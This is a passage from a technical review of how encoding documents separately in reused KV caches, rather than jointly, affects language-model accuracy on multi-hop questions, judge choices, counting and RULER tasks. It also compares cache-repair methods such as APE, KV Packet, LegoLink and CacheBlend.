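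Without fine-tuning, document order made no consistent difference. When the models answered immediately, four of the eight did better with forward order and four with backward. After fine-tuning, all eight did better with forward order, by 2.7 to 8.1 points, even though the training documents were in no particular order. Two-way attention reduced this advantage in every model and raised accuracy in the original order by 0.5 to 7.8 points.

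This suggests that fine-tuned models combine facts across documents to some extent during encoding, while models without such training either do little of this or do it in a way that doesn't depend on document order. The effect is largest for inference questions. On 2Wiki, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B scored 11.9 points higher with forward order on inference questions, compared with 3.3 points higher on compositional questions. The adapted Llama also lost the most on inference questions when documents were encoded separately.

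The advantage could have other causes, though. Forward order tends to put the document with the answer closer to the end of the prompt, which these models attend to more. Two-way attention also lets the words of a document attend to later words in the same document, which could improve the stored vectors without any exchange between documents. The study also always encodes the documents jointly. Even in backward order, the film article's stored vectors can include Ferreira's birthplace, so reversing the documents isn't equivalent to separating them.

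The study also removed the first document in the chain and tested two-hop questions whose first fact Qwen2.5-7B didn't know from memory. When the model answered immediately, its accuracy fell only from 26.0% to 20.8%, a relative loss of 20%, so most of its correct answers didn't depend on the chain. Yet in *CacheRepair*, Qwen2.5-3B lost 54% of its MuSiQue score with separate caches, also when answering immediately. Hiding the first document from the second should do less harm than deleting it. The models and scoring differ, but missing links between documents seem unlikely to cause so large a loss on their own.

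### Can written reasoning replace the missing links?

When Qwen2.5-7B reasoned in writing instead, removing the first document reduced its accuracy from 40.3% to 14.8%, so its answers evidently depend much more on the chain when it reasons this way. *Masking in Multi-hop QA* reports that written reasoning also raised accuracy on 2Wiki's inference questions, from 13.8% to 49.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 24.5% to 59.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. These results come from joint encoding, but the benefit should carry over to separate caches if missing links are the main problem, because once the model has written out the bridge, it only has to do a simple lookup.

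GPT-OSS-120B reasons in writing before it answers, but its scores still fell sharply on 2Wiki and MuSiQue, even with only the supporting documents. If it wrote out each step, it only had to search within one document at a time, and missing links between documents shouldn't have made those searches fail. In that case, the losses suggest that the model had trouble reading the joined caches. It may instead have skipped steps in its reasoning or settled on an answer too early. The published scores don't show which step went wrong. Ikeda and colleagues also didn't run the model without reasoning, so written reasoning may have prevented an even larger loss.

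Separate encoding can disrupt written reasoning even when there are no documents to link. In *Revisiting Parallel Context Windows* (2023), Yang, Liu and colleagues asked LLaMA-7B and Vicuna-13B 500 HotpotQA questions without source paragraphs. The prompt contained only worked examples of step-by-step reasoning, either in one sequence or split across two or three separately encoded windows.

| Worked examples | Windows | LLaMA-7B | Vicuna-13B |
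|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 18.6 | 23.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.7 | 3.3 |
| 6 | 1 | 20.1 | 23.6 |
| 6 | 3 | 16.3 | 22.5 |
| 18 | 1 | 20.3 | 24.6 |
| 18 | 3 | 18.3 | 22.8 |

With one example per window, accuracy fell sharply. With more examples in each window, it fell by at most four points. No example contained a fact that another example needed, so a failure to combine facts across windows is an unlikely cause. Yang and colleagues suspect that the repeated positions confused the models. They attributed 34% of the wrong answers to reasoning errors with separate windows, compared with 16% with a single sequence. With separate windows, the models misread the question more often and drew more false conclusions.

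These were small models from 2023, and the experiment used no position alignment, so it is weak evidence of how well a current model reasons over aligned caches. No published study seems to have tested the same recent model on the same documents under both separate and joint encoding, with and without written reasoning. Such a study would also need to compare the losses at each number of hops, because long chains are hard even with written reasoning and joint encoding. In *NovelHopQA* (2025), seven models that reasoned step by step over excerpts of 64,000 tokens scored about 12 points lower on average on four-hop questions than on one-hop questions.

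## Comparing, choosing and counting across documents

Some questions draw on several documents without following a chain from one to the next. Someone may want to know which of two towers is taller, which of four proposed solutions is best, or how many inspection reports mention a broken pump. These tasks differ in how much a model gains by combining the documents before it reads the question.

| Task | What each document's cache can hold on its own | What remains for question time | Gain from combining earlier |
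|---|---|---|---|
| Compare a named attribute | The value, such as a height | Two lookups and a comparison | Little |
| Choose the best long text | Its steps and claims | Finding where the texts differ and deciding which is right | Possibly large |
| Count or rank over all documents | Its own contribution to the total | Adding up the contributions, or matching repeats | Little if they add up, large if they overlap |

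Comparing a named attribute is the easiest of these tasks because the question specifies what to look up. This fits the small losses on comparison questions in HotpotQA and 2Wiki once a model had adapted to separate blocks.

A judge model asked to pick the best candidate isn't told which attribute to compare. Suppose two candidates solve the same arithmetic problem, and the second multiplies by 4 where the first multiplies by 3. If they are encoded jointly, the second candidate's "4" can attend to the matching step in the first, so its stored vectors can record the difference. If they are encoded independently, the judge has to find the difference when it reads the question, among perhaps hundreds of tokens. It could also rate each candidate separately and compare the ratings, but this works poorly when the candidates are nearly equal.

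### Four candidates and one judge

In *When KV Cache Reuse Fails in Multi-Agent Systems*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied systems in which several agents, each a language model with its own prompt, answer the same problem and a judge model picks the best answer. The agents have already computed caches for their answers, so the judge can reuse them instead of processing the text again. Shi and colleagues list only two earlier studies that compare methods for reusing caches across contexts, and of those, only this one measures choices.

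Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct served as both agents and judge. Each problem had four candidate answers, whose text stayed the same for every method. The problems were 1,319 school maths questions (GSM8K), 161 programming tasks (HumanEval) and 153 multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU). The judge had to pick a candidate and also give its own final answer, which yields two scores:

```
accuracy                 =  share of problems with a correct final answer

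judge consistency rate   =  share of problems where the judge picks the
                            same candidate as under joint encoding
```

If the judge picked at random, the consistency rate would be 25%.

The agents either wrote in turn, each after reading the earlier answers, or wrote independently. The judge saw the answers in their original order or shuffled, and the order was the same in the joint and cached runs.

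Besides position alignment, Liang and colleagues tested KVCOMM, a repair that stores examples of how a cache changed when the text before it changed. KVCOMM uses similar examples to estimate a correction, which it adds to the cache. If no example is close enough, it recomputes the block. In these tests, it recomputed between 33% and 70% of the candidate blocks. The table shows the judge consistency rate in percent.

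| Answers written | Order | Method | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In turn | Original | Alignment only | 31.4 | 50.9 | 64.6 |
| In turn | Shuffled | Alignment only | 27.5 | 19.9 | 23.6 |
| Independently | Original | Alignment only | 26.1 | 23.9 | 39.8 |
| Independently | Shuffled | Alignment only | 24.2 | 24.9 | 28.0 |
| In turn | Original | KVCOMM | 66.7 | 87.9 | 57.1 |
| In turn | Shuffled | KVCOMM | 39.9 | 51.8 | 21.7 |
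| Independently | Original | KVCOMM | 58.2 | 59.2 | 61.5 |
| Independently | Shuffled | KVCOMM | 46.4 | 34.4 | 32.9 |

With alignment alone, consistency is near chance in most conditions. It is highest for maths and programming answers written in turn and shown in their original order. There, the third answer's cache already contains information from the first two, because its agent had read them. Shuffling puts different answers before it, and consistency falls to chance. A fixed preference for one position, such as the first, wouldn't explain this drop, because both runs show the answers in the same order. The judge therefore seems more likely to make its usual choice when a cache contains information from the answers shown before it. But shuffling also lowers consistency on independently written programming answers, whose caches contain nothing from one another, so it must also reduce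 consistency in some other way.

Accuracy follows a different pattern. Each cell gives the percentage under joint encoding, then with alignment only.

| Answers written | Order | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In turn | Original | 45.1 / 49.0 | 71.3 / 11.8 | 33.5 / 46.0 |
| In turn | Shuffled | 44.4 / 39.9 | 70.5 / 17.0 | 31.7 / 49.1 |
| Independently | Original | 49.0 / 61.4 | 67.3 / 20.3 | 28.6 / 41.0 |
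| Independently | Shuffled | 51.6 / 36.6 | 70.3 / 19.9 | 25.6 / 50.3 |

On GSM8K, the judge seems to have had trouble reading the caches at all. The lack of comparisons between candidates can hardly explain why its score fell to between 12% and 20%. The agents are the same model as the judge, so copying the last line of any one candidate should have scored far higher.

The difference between accuracy and consistency is clearer with KVCOMM. For maths answers written in turn, it lowered accuracy by about 7 points whether the answers were in their original order or shuffled, but consistency was 88% in the original order and only 52% when shuffled. Operators who tracked only accuracy could miss this change in the judge's choices.

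### Blocking only the links between candidates

The caches in these tests came from the agents' prompts, so they lacked both the judge's instructions and the right earlier candidates. Liang and colleagues used a masking test to separate the effects of these two differences. They processed the judge's usual prompt in one pass but blocked attention from each candidate to the earlier ones. Every candidate could still attend to the instructions and the problem, and the judge could attend to everything when it answered.

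| Answers written | Order | Accuracy, joint | Accuracy, masked | Consistency, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In turn | Original | 45.09 | 43.79 | 28.76 |
| In turn | Shuffled | 44.44 | 45.10 | 32.03 |
| Independently | Original | 49.02 | 48.37 | 22.22 |
| Independently | Shuffled | 54.25 | 47.71 | 31.37 |

In the first row, accuracy barely changes, but the judge picks its usual candidate only 28.76% of the time. Removing the links between candidates is enough to lower consistency to about the level of alignment-only reuse on MMLU. This directly supports the idea that some tasks use integration during encoding, since neither wrong positions nor a foreign prompt can explain the drop.

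The accuracies match those for MMLU, so the test appears to use the same 153 questions. If so, the drop from 45.09% to 43.79% is a difference of two questions, and 28.76% is 44 correct answers, with a 95% interval of roughly 22% to 36%. The joint accuracy in the last row is less certain because the paper's main results give 51.63% for what seems to be the same condition.

Chance agreement is 25% only if at least one of the two judges spreads its choices evenly. If both picked the first candidate 70% of the time and each of the other three 10% of the time, they would agree on 52% of problems by chance. If one judge instead favoured the last candidate just as strongly, they would agree on only 16%. Liang and colleagues do not report how often the judge picked each position, so a change in position preference could account for part of the result.

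Two features of the set-up probably make the judge's choice unusually sensitive to encoding. First, the instructions and the problem come before the candidates, so under joint encoding the model processes the candidates with the comparison task already in context. That cue is missing when documents are encoded before anyone has asked a question. Second, the published template for maths problems requires the judge to name its choice on the first line, before it writes a justification and then the final answer. If the MMLU template does the same, the judge makes its choice before any written reasoning but gives its final answer after it. That could explain why masking changes the choices so much more than the accuracy. A judge that wrote out its comparison first might be more consistent.

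Liang and colleagues also measured the judge's attention at question time, as it generated its first token. With reused caches, attention to the instructions and the first candidate was about the same as usual, but attention to later candidates was lower and less predictable. Missing links between the candidates or unfamiliar caches could have caused this change.

### When the usual choice is wrong

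A judge that departs from its usual choice hasn't necessarily made a mistake, because its choice under joint encoding may be wrong. On HumanEval, every reuse method scored higher than joint encoding in all four conditions, so agreeing with the joint judge did not indicate better performance. But accuracy measures the judge's own final answer, so it doesn't show whether the new choices were better. The paper doesn't report how often the selected candidate was correct.

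The judge sometimes selects a different agent under KVCOMM than under joint encoding without changing the answer. In one GSM8K example, the first and fourth agents give nearly identical correct solutions with the answer $12, while the second and third make the same mistake and get $16. The judge selects the first agent under joint encoding and the fourth under KVCOMM. Liang and colleagues argue that the change still matters when people need to know which agent's work a system relied on. But it is little evidence of whether the judge can tell good solutions from bad ones. Ties like this may be common, because all four agents had the same prompt and low randomness.

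The study also doesn't measure how easily the joint judge's choices change. The judge's consistency with itself is 100% by construction, because it always chooses its most likely output. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that several judge models changed verdicts when re-run on identical inputs. Stability differed about fortyfold between judges, though some of that difference may come from uncontrolled caching on the servers. If a harmless rewording of the instructions changed half the joint judge's choices, a consistency of 50% with reused caches would not be concerning. Counting only problems where the candidates differ in correctness would also remove the ties.

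Small net changes in accuracy can also hide many changed answers. In *Budgeted Cache Repair for Cross-Context KV-Cache Reuse*, Kang and Yoo (2026) ran 300 GSM8K problems through a group of agents built on Llama-3.1-8B, once with joint encoding and once with KVCOMM's cache reuse. With reuse, the agents missed 23 problems they had solved with joint encoding and solved 10 they had missed. The outcome changed on 33 problems, but the score fell by only 4.3 points. Reuse scored slightly higher on the first 60 problems, because KVCOMM had not yet stored many examples and recomputed more often. Kang and Yoo measured changes in correctness, not which candidate an agent prefers.

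### More candidates and larger models

Liang and colleagues tested other numbers of candidates and other models on shuffled MMLU answers written in turn. More candidates often raised accuracy but steadily lowered consistency. Some of that decline is arithmetic, since chance agreement falls from 50% with two candidates to 12.5% with eight. For N equally likely candidates, a fairer measure would be

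```
agreement above chance  =  (consistency − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N)
```

For the masked judge's 28.76%, this gives .05. KVCOMM's 39.9% in the shuffled condition gives .20.

Larger models answered more accurately, but their choices didn't become reliably more consistent. This comparison covered Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on the same 153 questions, so it could have missed a moderate improvement. Storing 20 examples per agent for KVCOMM instead of 5 raised the share of reused candidate blocks from 32% to 57% but didn't improve consistency, which went from 40% to 35%.

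The results for the 3-billion-parameter judge may also not apply to stronger models. With KVCOMM, the judge lost 28 points of accuracy on independently written GSM8K answers. In Kang and Yoo's tests with an 8-billion-parameter model, the average loss on GSM8K was under 4 points, even though KVCOMM supplied more than half the caches. On HumanEval, a 7-billion-parameter coding model scored 86.1% with joint encoding and 85.8% with KVCOMM. The two studies arrange their agents differently, so model size may not explain the whole difference. But no published result here shows that a large current model would get worse at judging in the same way.

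### Counts that add up and counts that don't

Counting can look like a single task, but the counts people ask for differ in whether separate tallies are enough. Take four invented inspection reports:

| Report | Mentions a pump fault | Authors | Number of authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Ito, Khan | 2 |
| 2 | No | Khan, Silva | 2 |
| 3 | Yes | Ito, Khan, Mensah | 3 |
| 4 | Yes | Silva | 1 |

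To count the reports that mention a pump fault, the model can assign each report a 1 if it mentions one and a 0 if it doesn't, then add the numbers, as in 1 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 3. Each report's number depends only on that report, so the reports can be encoded separately for this count.

Adding the separate tallies doesn't give the number of distinct authors. The tallies add up to 8, but only 4 people wrote the reports. From the tallies alone, the answer could be anything from 3, if the largest group includes everyone, to 8, if nobody appears twice. To find the actual number, the model has to match names across reports.

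Joint encoding can do this matching in advance. "Khan" in report 2 can attend to "Khan" in report 1, so its stored vector can mark a repeat. Each report's contribution is then the number of authors who haven't appeared earlier. If A_i is the set of authors of report i, the total is

```
distinct authors  =  Σ (i = 1 to n)  |A_i \ (A_1 ∪ ... ∪ A_(i−1))|

                  =  2 + 1 + 1 + 0  =  4
```

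where the backslash removes names that have already appeared. With the repeats marked, the contributions add up, so the model can count them as easily as the pump faults. Under independent encoding, the model can still write the names one at a time, leave out any it has already written, and count the list. Distinct counts therefore need early integration mainly when the model has to answer at once.

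Ranking has a similar trap. Suppose three reports list these numbers of failures:

| Part | Report 1 | Report 2 | Report 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Sensor | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Seal | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Valve | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

The valve fails most often across all the reports, but in each report some other part fails more often. Adding up the full counts from every report gives the right answer, while using only each report's most frequent failure would give the wrong one. A model that encodes the reports separately therefore has to keep the count for every part.

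Even additive counts can be hard for reasons unrelated to separate encoding. An attention head computes a weighted average, so if it attends equally to every report, it gets the same 0.75 whether 3 of 4 reports mention a fault or 30 of 40 do. To recover the count, the model also needs the total number of reports. This difficulty exists under joint encoding too, so a low score on a counting task doesn't by itself show that separate encoding is the cause.

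### What RULER asks

*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024), the source of the artificial tests in *LinearKV*, is the main benchmark that separates these demands. It has 13 tasks with adjustable length and difficulty. Eight involve retrieval, one involves following links, two involve word frequencies, and two use ordinary question-answering datasets with added distractors.

| Task | What the model has to do | Does it need links between blocks? |
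|---|---|---|
| Single retrieval | Find the one number planted under a label | No |
| Multi-key retrieval | Find one number among others planted under different labels | No |
| Multi-value retrieval | Return every number planted under one label | No, but it has to avoid omissions |
| Multi-query retrieval | Return the numbers for several labels | No |
| Variable tracking | Given X1 = 12345, X2 = X1 and X3 = X2, list every variable equal to 12345 | Yes, or one lookup after another |
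| Common words | Name the ten words that occur more often than the rest | No, if the model keeps every word's count |
| Frequent words | Name the three most frequent made-up words | No, if the model keeps the leading counts |

In variable tracking, the model can use its own output. Once it has written "X1", it can search for the variable set to X1, and so on. The task is therefore more like a multi-hop question answered with written reasoning than one answered immediately.

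The two word tasks differ in how clear the answer is within each block. For the frequent-words task, RULER draws words from a Zeta distribution, in which the word of rank k makes up a share k^(−α)/ζ(α) of the text. The top-ranked word is meaningless filler, so the answers are the words ranked 2 to 4. With α = 2, as in the published example, these make up 15.2%, 6.8% and 3.8% of the text, and the fifth-ranked word makes up 2.4%. In a block of 500 words, the three answers appear about 76, 34 and 19 times and the fifth-ranked word about 12 times, so the counts within most blocks will give the right order.

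For common words, the evidence is spread more thinly across blocks. Suppose each common word occurs 32 times across 16 blocks and each other word 8 times. A block then contains an average of two copies of each common word and half a copy of each other word, so in some blocks a less common word will appear more often than a common one. The model can still recover the correct totals, but only if it keeps the small counts from every block. This could explain why Qwen3.6-27B in *LinearKV* could still name the three most frequent words from separate caches but almost never all ten.

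### Pulsar Attention and RULER's categories

The most recent breakdown by RULER category is in *Dropping the Anchor* (Sood, Acharya and Nayak, 2026), which introduces Pulsar Attention, a system for spreading one long prompt across several processors. The system encodes the prompt in blocks but gives each block some text from the others. An earlier system, Star Attention, does the same but chooses different text.

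| Encoding | What a later block can attend to, besides its own text |
|---|---|
| Independent | Nothing |
| Star Attention | A copy of the whole first block |
| Pulsar Attention | The first 64 tokens of the prompt, and about an eighth of each earlier block |
| Joint | Everything earlier |

Pulsar Attention chooses the extracts before any question arrives. It divides each block into chunks of 32 tokens and scores a chunk by its rarest token:

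```
score(chunk)  =  max over tokens t of  log(number of blocks / blocks containing t)
```

With eight blocks, a name that occurs in only one of them gives its chunk a score of log 8, or about 2.1, while a chunk whose words all occur in every block scores 0. The system puts the highest-scoring chunks in front of the later blocks during encoding and then discards the chunks' caches. When processing the question, the system attends to each block once, as under joint encoding.

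Both systems still let some information pass between blocks, so neither tests fully independent encoding. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Llama-3.1-8B on prompts of 128,000 tokens.

| Task | Joint | Pulsar Attention | Star Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single retrieval | 99.7 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Multi-key retrieval | 83.9 | 78.7 | 80.1 |
| Multi-value retrieval | 91.6 | 63.5 | 82.7 |
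| Multi-query retrieval | 97.8 | 97.0 | 96.6 |
| Variable tracking | 61.8 | 61.0 | 62.8 |
| Common words | 0.04 | 81.2 | 0.04 |
| Frequent words | 72.3 | 80.7 | 75.9 |
| Question answering | 58.8 | 54.5 | 54.8 |
| Average of all 13 tasks | 76.3 | 79.1 | 74.4 |

Pulsar Attention has the best average only because of the common-words task. Without it, joint encoding rises from last to first with an average of about 82.7, followed by Star Attention at 80.6 and Pulsar Attention at 78.9. The joint model can't do this task at this length, so the task can't show a loss from separating the blocks.

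Sood and colleagues suggest that the gain comes from the extracts reducing interference from irrelevant tokens, but say that they haven't established this. Shorter encoding passes are another possible reason. Pulsar Attention's longest pass here was about 31,000 tokens, with a block of about 16,000 and the rest extracts. Star Attention's was about 64,000, with a block of 32,000 and a first block of the same size in front. Llama-3.1-8B's joint score on RULER drops from 92.2 at 16,000 tokens to 76.3 at 128,000, so it may encode shorter passages better.

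Multi-value retrieval has the largest loss, even though each planted sentence contains both the label and its number. Sood and colleagues think their extracts miss some numbers because the numbers don't look rare enough. It is unclear why this would matter, since the question attends to every block's own cache whether or not the extracts include the sentence. Joint encoding may help the model tell the values apart, because the second sentence about a label can attend to the first, which gives the two distinguishable vectors. Without that attention, the model may lose track of which values it has already listed. Nobody has tested this, but *LinearKV* found a large loss on the same task with fully separate caches.

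On less artificial material, both systems score close to joint encoding. They are within 0.2 points of its score of 31.9 on summarizing a long book, and within half a point of its 69.4 on multiple-choice questions about a book.

### What the first block supplied

*Star Attention* (Acharya, Jia and Ginsburg, 2024) shows more clearly what happens when the shared text is missing. It compares different texts placed in front of each later block, using four of RULER's retrieval tasks, in which no block needs information from another.

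| Text in front of each later block | 64,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Joint encoding, for comparison | 99.5 | 98.5 |
| Nothing | 60.1 | 73.8 |
| One token, repeated | 0 | 0 |
| Random tokens | 90.6 | 82.6 |
| The first block's tokens, shuffled | 93.0 | 90.8 |
| The previous block | 94.2 | 96.1 |
| The first block | 97.6 | 97.5 |

When Star Attention puts nothing in front of each block, retrieval scores fall by 25 to 39 points, even with only four blocks. Random tokens contain no facts, but putting them there recovers about three quarters of the loss at 64,000 tokens and a third at 128,000. Much of the loss is therefore not caused by missing information. Star Attention's results on other tasks already include the benefit of putting the first block in front.

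On RULER, Acharya and colleagues report that Star Attention scores about the same as joint encoding on retrieval and question answering, lower on variable tracking and higher on the word tasks. They attribute the loss on variable tracking to the missing links between blocks, and the gain on word tasks to local tallies that the model combines when it processes the question. Both results fit the predictions from task structure, except that at 128,000 tokens Star Attention did slightly better than joint encoding on variable tracking, which Acharya and colleagues say may be noise.

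The first block also preserves many of the links that variable tracking needs. If two connected statements fall at random among four equal blocks, they share a block in 1/4 of cases, and in another 3/8 the earlier one is in the first block and the later one is in a different block. Star Attention therefore keeps the link in 5/8 of cases, compared with 1/4 for fully separate blocks. With 16 separate blocks, as when *LinearKV* cuts 8,000 tokens into chunks of 512, only 1/16 of links remain. This may partly explain why variable tracking held up with Star Attention but almost completely failed in *LinearKV*, although the hybrid model in *LinearKV* adds difficulties of its own.

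### Counting in ordinary documents

None of these studies measures counting over ordinary documents with separate caches. RULER's word tasks use artificial lists, and its scoring checks only whether the expected words appear in the output. It also has no task like counting distinct authors, where adding up correct counts from each document would count some authors more than once. The gains on frequent words are therefore evidence, at most, about counts that can simply be added across documents.

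A direct test could ask two questions about the same set of inspection reports: how many mention a fault, and how many different people wrote them. The reports would be chosen so that both answers are the same, say 7. The test would score each question with the reports encoded jointly, with separate caches, and in a version where the model lists the items before giving a number. If missing integration matters, separate encoding should harm immediate answers about authors more than those about faults, and listing the names should remove most of the difference. If both counts suffer equally, overlap between the documents isn't the problem.

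## Missing integration or unfamiliar caches

Separate encoding removes the links between documents, but it also gives the model a prompt unlike any it met in training. Joined caches are unusual in three ways:

- The model processed the first tokens of every block as the start of a text, so the prompt has many beginnings.
- Without position alignment, the blocks occupy the same positions.
- The question's attention spreads more evenly over the tokens than usual.

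A repair can address all three while leaving the documents separate, so the repairs serve as tests of the two explanations.

### Many beginnings and flatter attention

The weights in an attention head always add up to 1, even when no earlier token is relevant. In many heads, most of the weight goes to the first few tokens of the text, which seem to absorb attention that isn't needed elsewhere. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks. An ordinary prompt has sinks only at its start, while a prompt made of joined blocks has them at the start of every block:

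```
joint:         S......................................  question
independent:   S........  S........  S........  S......  question

S = attention sink
```

Attention entropy measures how evenly a head spreads its weights. With p_i for the weight on token i,

```
H  =  − Σ p_i log p_i

weights .97, .01, .01, .01    H = 0.17
weights .25, .25, .25, .25    H = 1.39
```

A lookup needs low entropy, because nearly all the weight has to go to the token that holds the answer.

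Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024, *Attention Entropy is a Key Factor*) cut prompts of about 8,000 tokens into 2 to 64 pieces and encoded each piece separately with Llama-3.1-8B, using the same range of positions for every piece. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for questions with retrieved passages (three lookup datasets and HotpotQA), tasks taught by worked examples, and artificial tests of finding an item planted in a long text.

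| Pieces | Links between tokens removed | Retrieved passages | Worked examples | Planted items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (joint) | 0% | 60.3 | 66.0 | 99.5 |
| 2 | 50% | 59.5 | 63.6 | 94.8 |
| 8 | 88% | 48.8 | 44.4 | 41.0 |
| 16 | 94% | 41.8 | 34.0 | 2.2 |
| 64 | 98% | 33.0 | 10.8 | 0.0 |

Splitting the prompt into two pieces removes about half the links but lowers the score on the retrieved passages by less than a point. Going from 8 pieces to 64 removes only another tenth of the links but more than doubles the drop in score. The number of pieces therefore seems to matter more than the number of missing links. The planted items also support this, since each is complete within its piece.

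Entropy rose with the number of pieces. When the task was just to predict text, the correlation between entropy and the model's error was about .95. Zhang and colleagues traced the rise to the keys, which are shorter vectors on average when the pieces are encoded separately. Shorter keys give smaller attention scores and smaller differences between them. In the earlier example with 8,000 competing tokens, shrinking every score by a quarter would reduce the right token's margin from 12 to 9 and its weight from 95% to 50%.

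Zhang and colleagues tested two remedies to see whether flat attention causes the errors. In one, they put the same short instruction in front of every piece, so that the pieces share one set of sinks. The wording hardly mattered, and even line breaks helped. In the other, they let the question attend only to the few pieces that attracted the most attention. With 64 pieces and the best number of selected pieces for each task, this selection raised accuracy from 33.0% to 48.8% on retrieved passages, from 10.8% to 36.0% on worked examples and from 0% to 24.9% on planted items.

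Neither remedy passes anything between pieces, so a good part of the loss could be recovered without restoring links between them. But selecting pieces also removes distractors, which may help for other reasons. Selection sometimes lowered entropy below its level under joint encoding, yet accuracy was still lower than under joint encoding, so flat attention can't be the whole problem. In another test, the researchers combined keys from joint encoding with values from separate encoding. Outside plain text prediction, this did not always beat their two remedies, which suggests that the values matter too.

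### How four repairs work

These repairs differ in whether they let information pass between documents.

| Repair | What it does | Can facts pass between documents? |
|---|---|---|
| APE | Encodes every block behind the same prefix, then sharpens and rescales the question's attention to the blocks | No |
| KV Packet | Places a few trained vectors before and after each block when encoding it | No |
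| LegoLink | Recomputes the first two tokens of each block after the first | Only into those two tokens |
| CacheBlend | Recomputes about 15% of the document tokens | Only into those tokens |

Adaptive parallel encoding (APE) sharpens attention by dividing the scores by a temperature below 1. If separate encoding has reduced the margin between two scores from 12 to 9, a temperature of 0.75 brings it back to 12. A separate scaling factor adjusts how much attention the blocks receive. *APE* (2025) reports that results are sensitive to both values and that setting them automatically is hard when prompts vary in length and content.

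KV Packet leaves the model unchanged and trains only the added vectors to match the model's usual output. Every block gets the same vectors, so they can't carry a fact from one document to the next.

CacheBlend does pass information between documents. Tachibana, Miyashita and Deguchi (2026), in *Fine-Tuning a KV Cache Concatenation-Aware Model or Recomputing KV Caches?*, describe the method, which takes three steps:

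1. At an early layer, the system compares the stored vectors with those from joint encoding.
2. It selects the tokens with the largest differences.
3. The model recomputes these tokens in the later layers, where they can attend to all earlier documents.

If "Ana Ferreira" in the article about her is among the selected tokens, its new vectors can include information about the film credit from the other article. Otherwise, its vectors don't change.

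### What the repairs recover

Shi and colleagues ran all four on the same questions. The table gives the average gap recovered by five models. The percentages show how much of the loss left by position alignment each repair removes. For multi-hop questions, the calculation is

```
share removed  =  (repair − alignment) / (1 − alignment)

APE:              (.496 − .209) / (1 − .209)  =  36%
CacheBlend:       (.436 − .209) / (1 − .209)  =  29%
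```

| Repair | Scientific papers | Single documents | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position alignment only | .63 | .55 | .21 |
| APE | .61 (−7%) | .70 (34%) | .50 (36%) |
| KV Packet | .79 (43%) | .74 (42%) | .52 (39%) |
| LegoLink | .80 (46%) | .73 (40%) | .46 (32%) |
| CacheBlend | .87 (64%) | .81 (57%) | .44 (29%) |

On multi-hop questions, the two repairs that keep documents isolated do better than CacheBlend, even though CacheBlend can restore the most links between documents. This is hard to explain if missing links cause most of the multi-hop loss. But the 15% of tokens that CacheBlend recomputes may be too few. A bridge question can depend on a single name, and CacheBlend chooses its tokens before the question arrives, so it may miss that name.

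CacheBlend does best on the scientific papers and single documents, where a 512-token window often depends on an earlier one. The Wikipedia articles in the multi-hop questions mostly make sense by themselves. Missing context may therefore matter more between windows of a split document than between whole articles, even though multi-hop questions are the usual example of the problem.

LegoLink achieves almost as much as KV Packet by recomputing about 0.4% of the tokens, the first two in each block. Those two tokens can hold little information from the other documents, and the rest of the block never attends to those documents, so the gain more likely comes from weakening the extra sinks. A version of LegoLink that recomputes nothing still removes 20% of the multi-hop loss. This version seems to be the method that Tachibana and colleagues call Link0, which encodes each block after some prefix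 tokens to weaken the block's own sink.

The choice of tokens also matters. In a test where Qwen3-8B answered from other agents' reports, Shi and colleagues had CacheBlend recompute randomly chosen tokens instead of those with the largest differences. This removed most of CacheBlend's gain where reuse had done the most damage. Both explanations predict this, because the tokens with the largest differences include the sinks as well as words that depend on earlier documents.

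### Five models, half the gap

Averages hide large differences between models. These are the multi-hop results for each one:

| Model | Alignment only | APE | KV Packet | LegoLink | CacheBlend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | .32 | .55 | .54 | .51 | .45 |
| Qwen3-8B | .03 | .49 | .47 | .50 | .44 |
| Qwen3-14B | .19 | .50 | .56 | .43 | .39 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | .10 | .42 | .41 | .49 | .57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | .41 | .52 | .61 | .39 | .33 |

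With alignment alone, recovery ranges from .03 to .41. APE narrows the range to .42–.55. Qwen3-8B, which looked almost unable to use separately encoded articles, recovers about half the gap once APE adjusts its attention. Most of the difference between models therefore seems to come from how well they handle joined caches rather than how well they combine documents at question time.

The two models at the bottom of the table show opposite results. On Llama-3.1-8B, both repairs that recompute tokens score slightly below alignment alone, while APE and KV Packet help. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, CacheBlend does best.

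APE and KV Packet still leave about half the gap on multi-hop questions, which either missing links between articles or compounding errors could explain. If a multi-hop question takes two lookups and errors compound, the expected recovery is the square of single-document recovery, or .70² = .49 for APE and .74² = .54 for KV Packet. The measured averages are .50 and .52. Individual models fit less well. For example, KV Packet on Qwen3-30B-A3B recovers only .41 instead of the expected .67. CacheBlend's average is also well below its expected recovery, at .44 instead of .65, which could be because it repairs references inside a document better than links between articles.

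KVCOMM, the repair that uses stored examples to correct caches, scored higher than all of these on multi-hop questions, at .999, but it did so without reusing any caches. No document recurred among those questions, so KVCOMM had no stored examples and recomputed everything. On scientific papers, it reused caches for 45% of the questions and scored .546. If the other 55% lost nothing from being recomputed, they would contribute .55 by themselves, so the reused caches would have helped about as little as having no documents.

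### More recomputation and a learned correction

Recomputing more than 15% can show whether 15% is too little. Wang and colleagues did this while testing their own repair method, CacheRepair, a small network that predicts a correction for every token. Its input is the joined caches and the document tokens, but not the question. It is trained on pairs of joint and separate caches of the same texts, and it passes information from earlier blocks to later ones.

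The table gives F1 scores in percent for Llama-3.1-8B on 500 questions from each dataset. The scores for 60% recomputation come from the published differences between CacheBlend and CacheRepair.

| Dataset | Joint | Alignment only | KV Packet | CacheBlend, 10% | CacheBlend, 60% | CacheRepair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 39.5 | 20.5 | 24.6 | 28.5 | 36.0 | 35.2 |
| HotpotQA | 68.0 | 43.9 | 50.9 | not reported | 65.0 | 61.2 |
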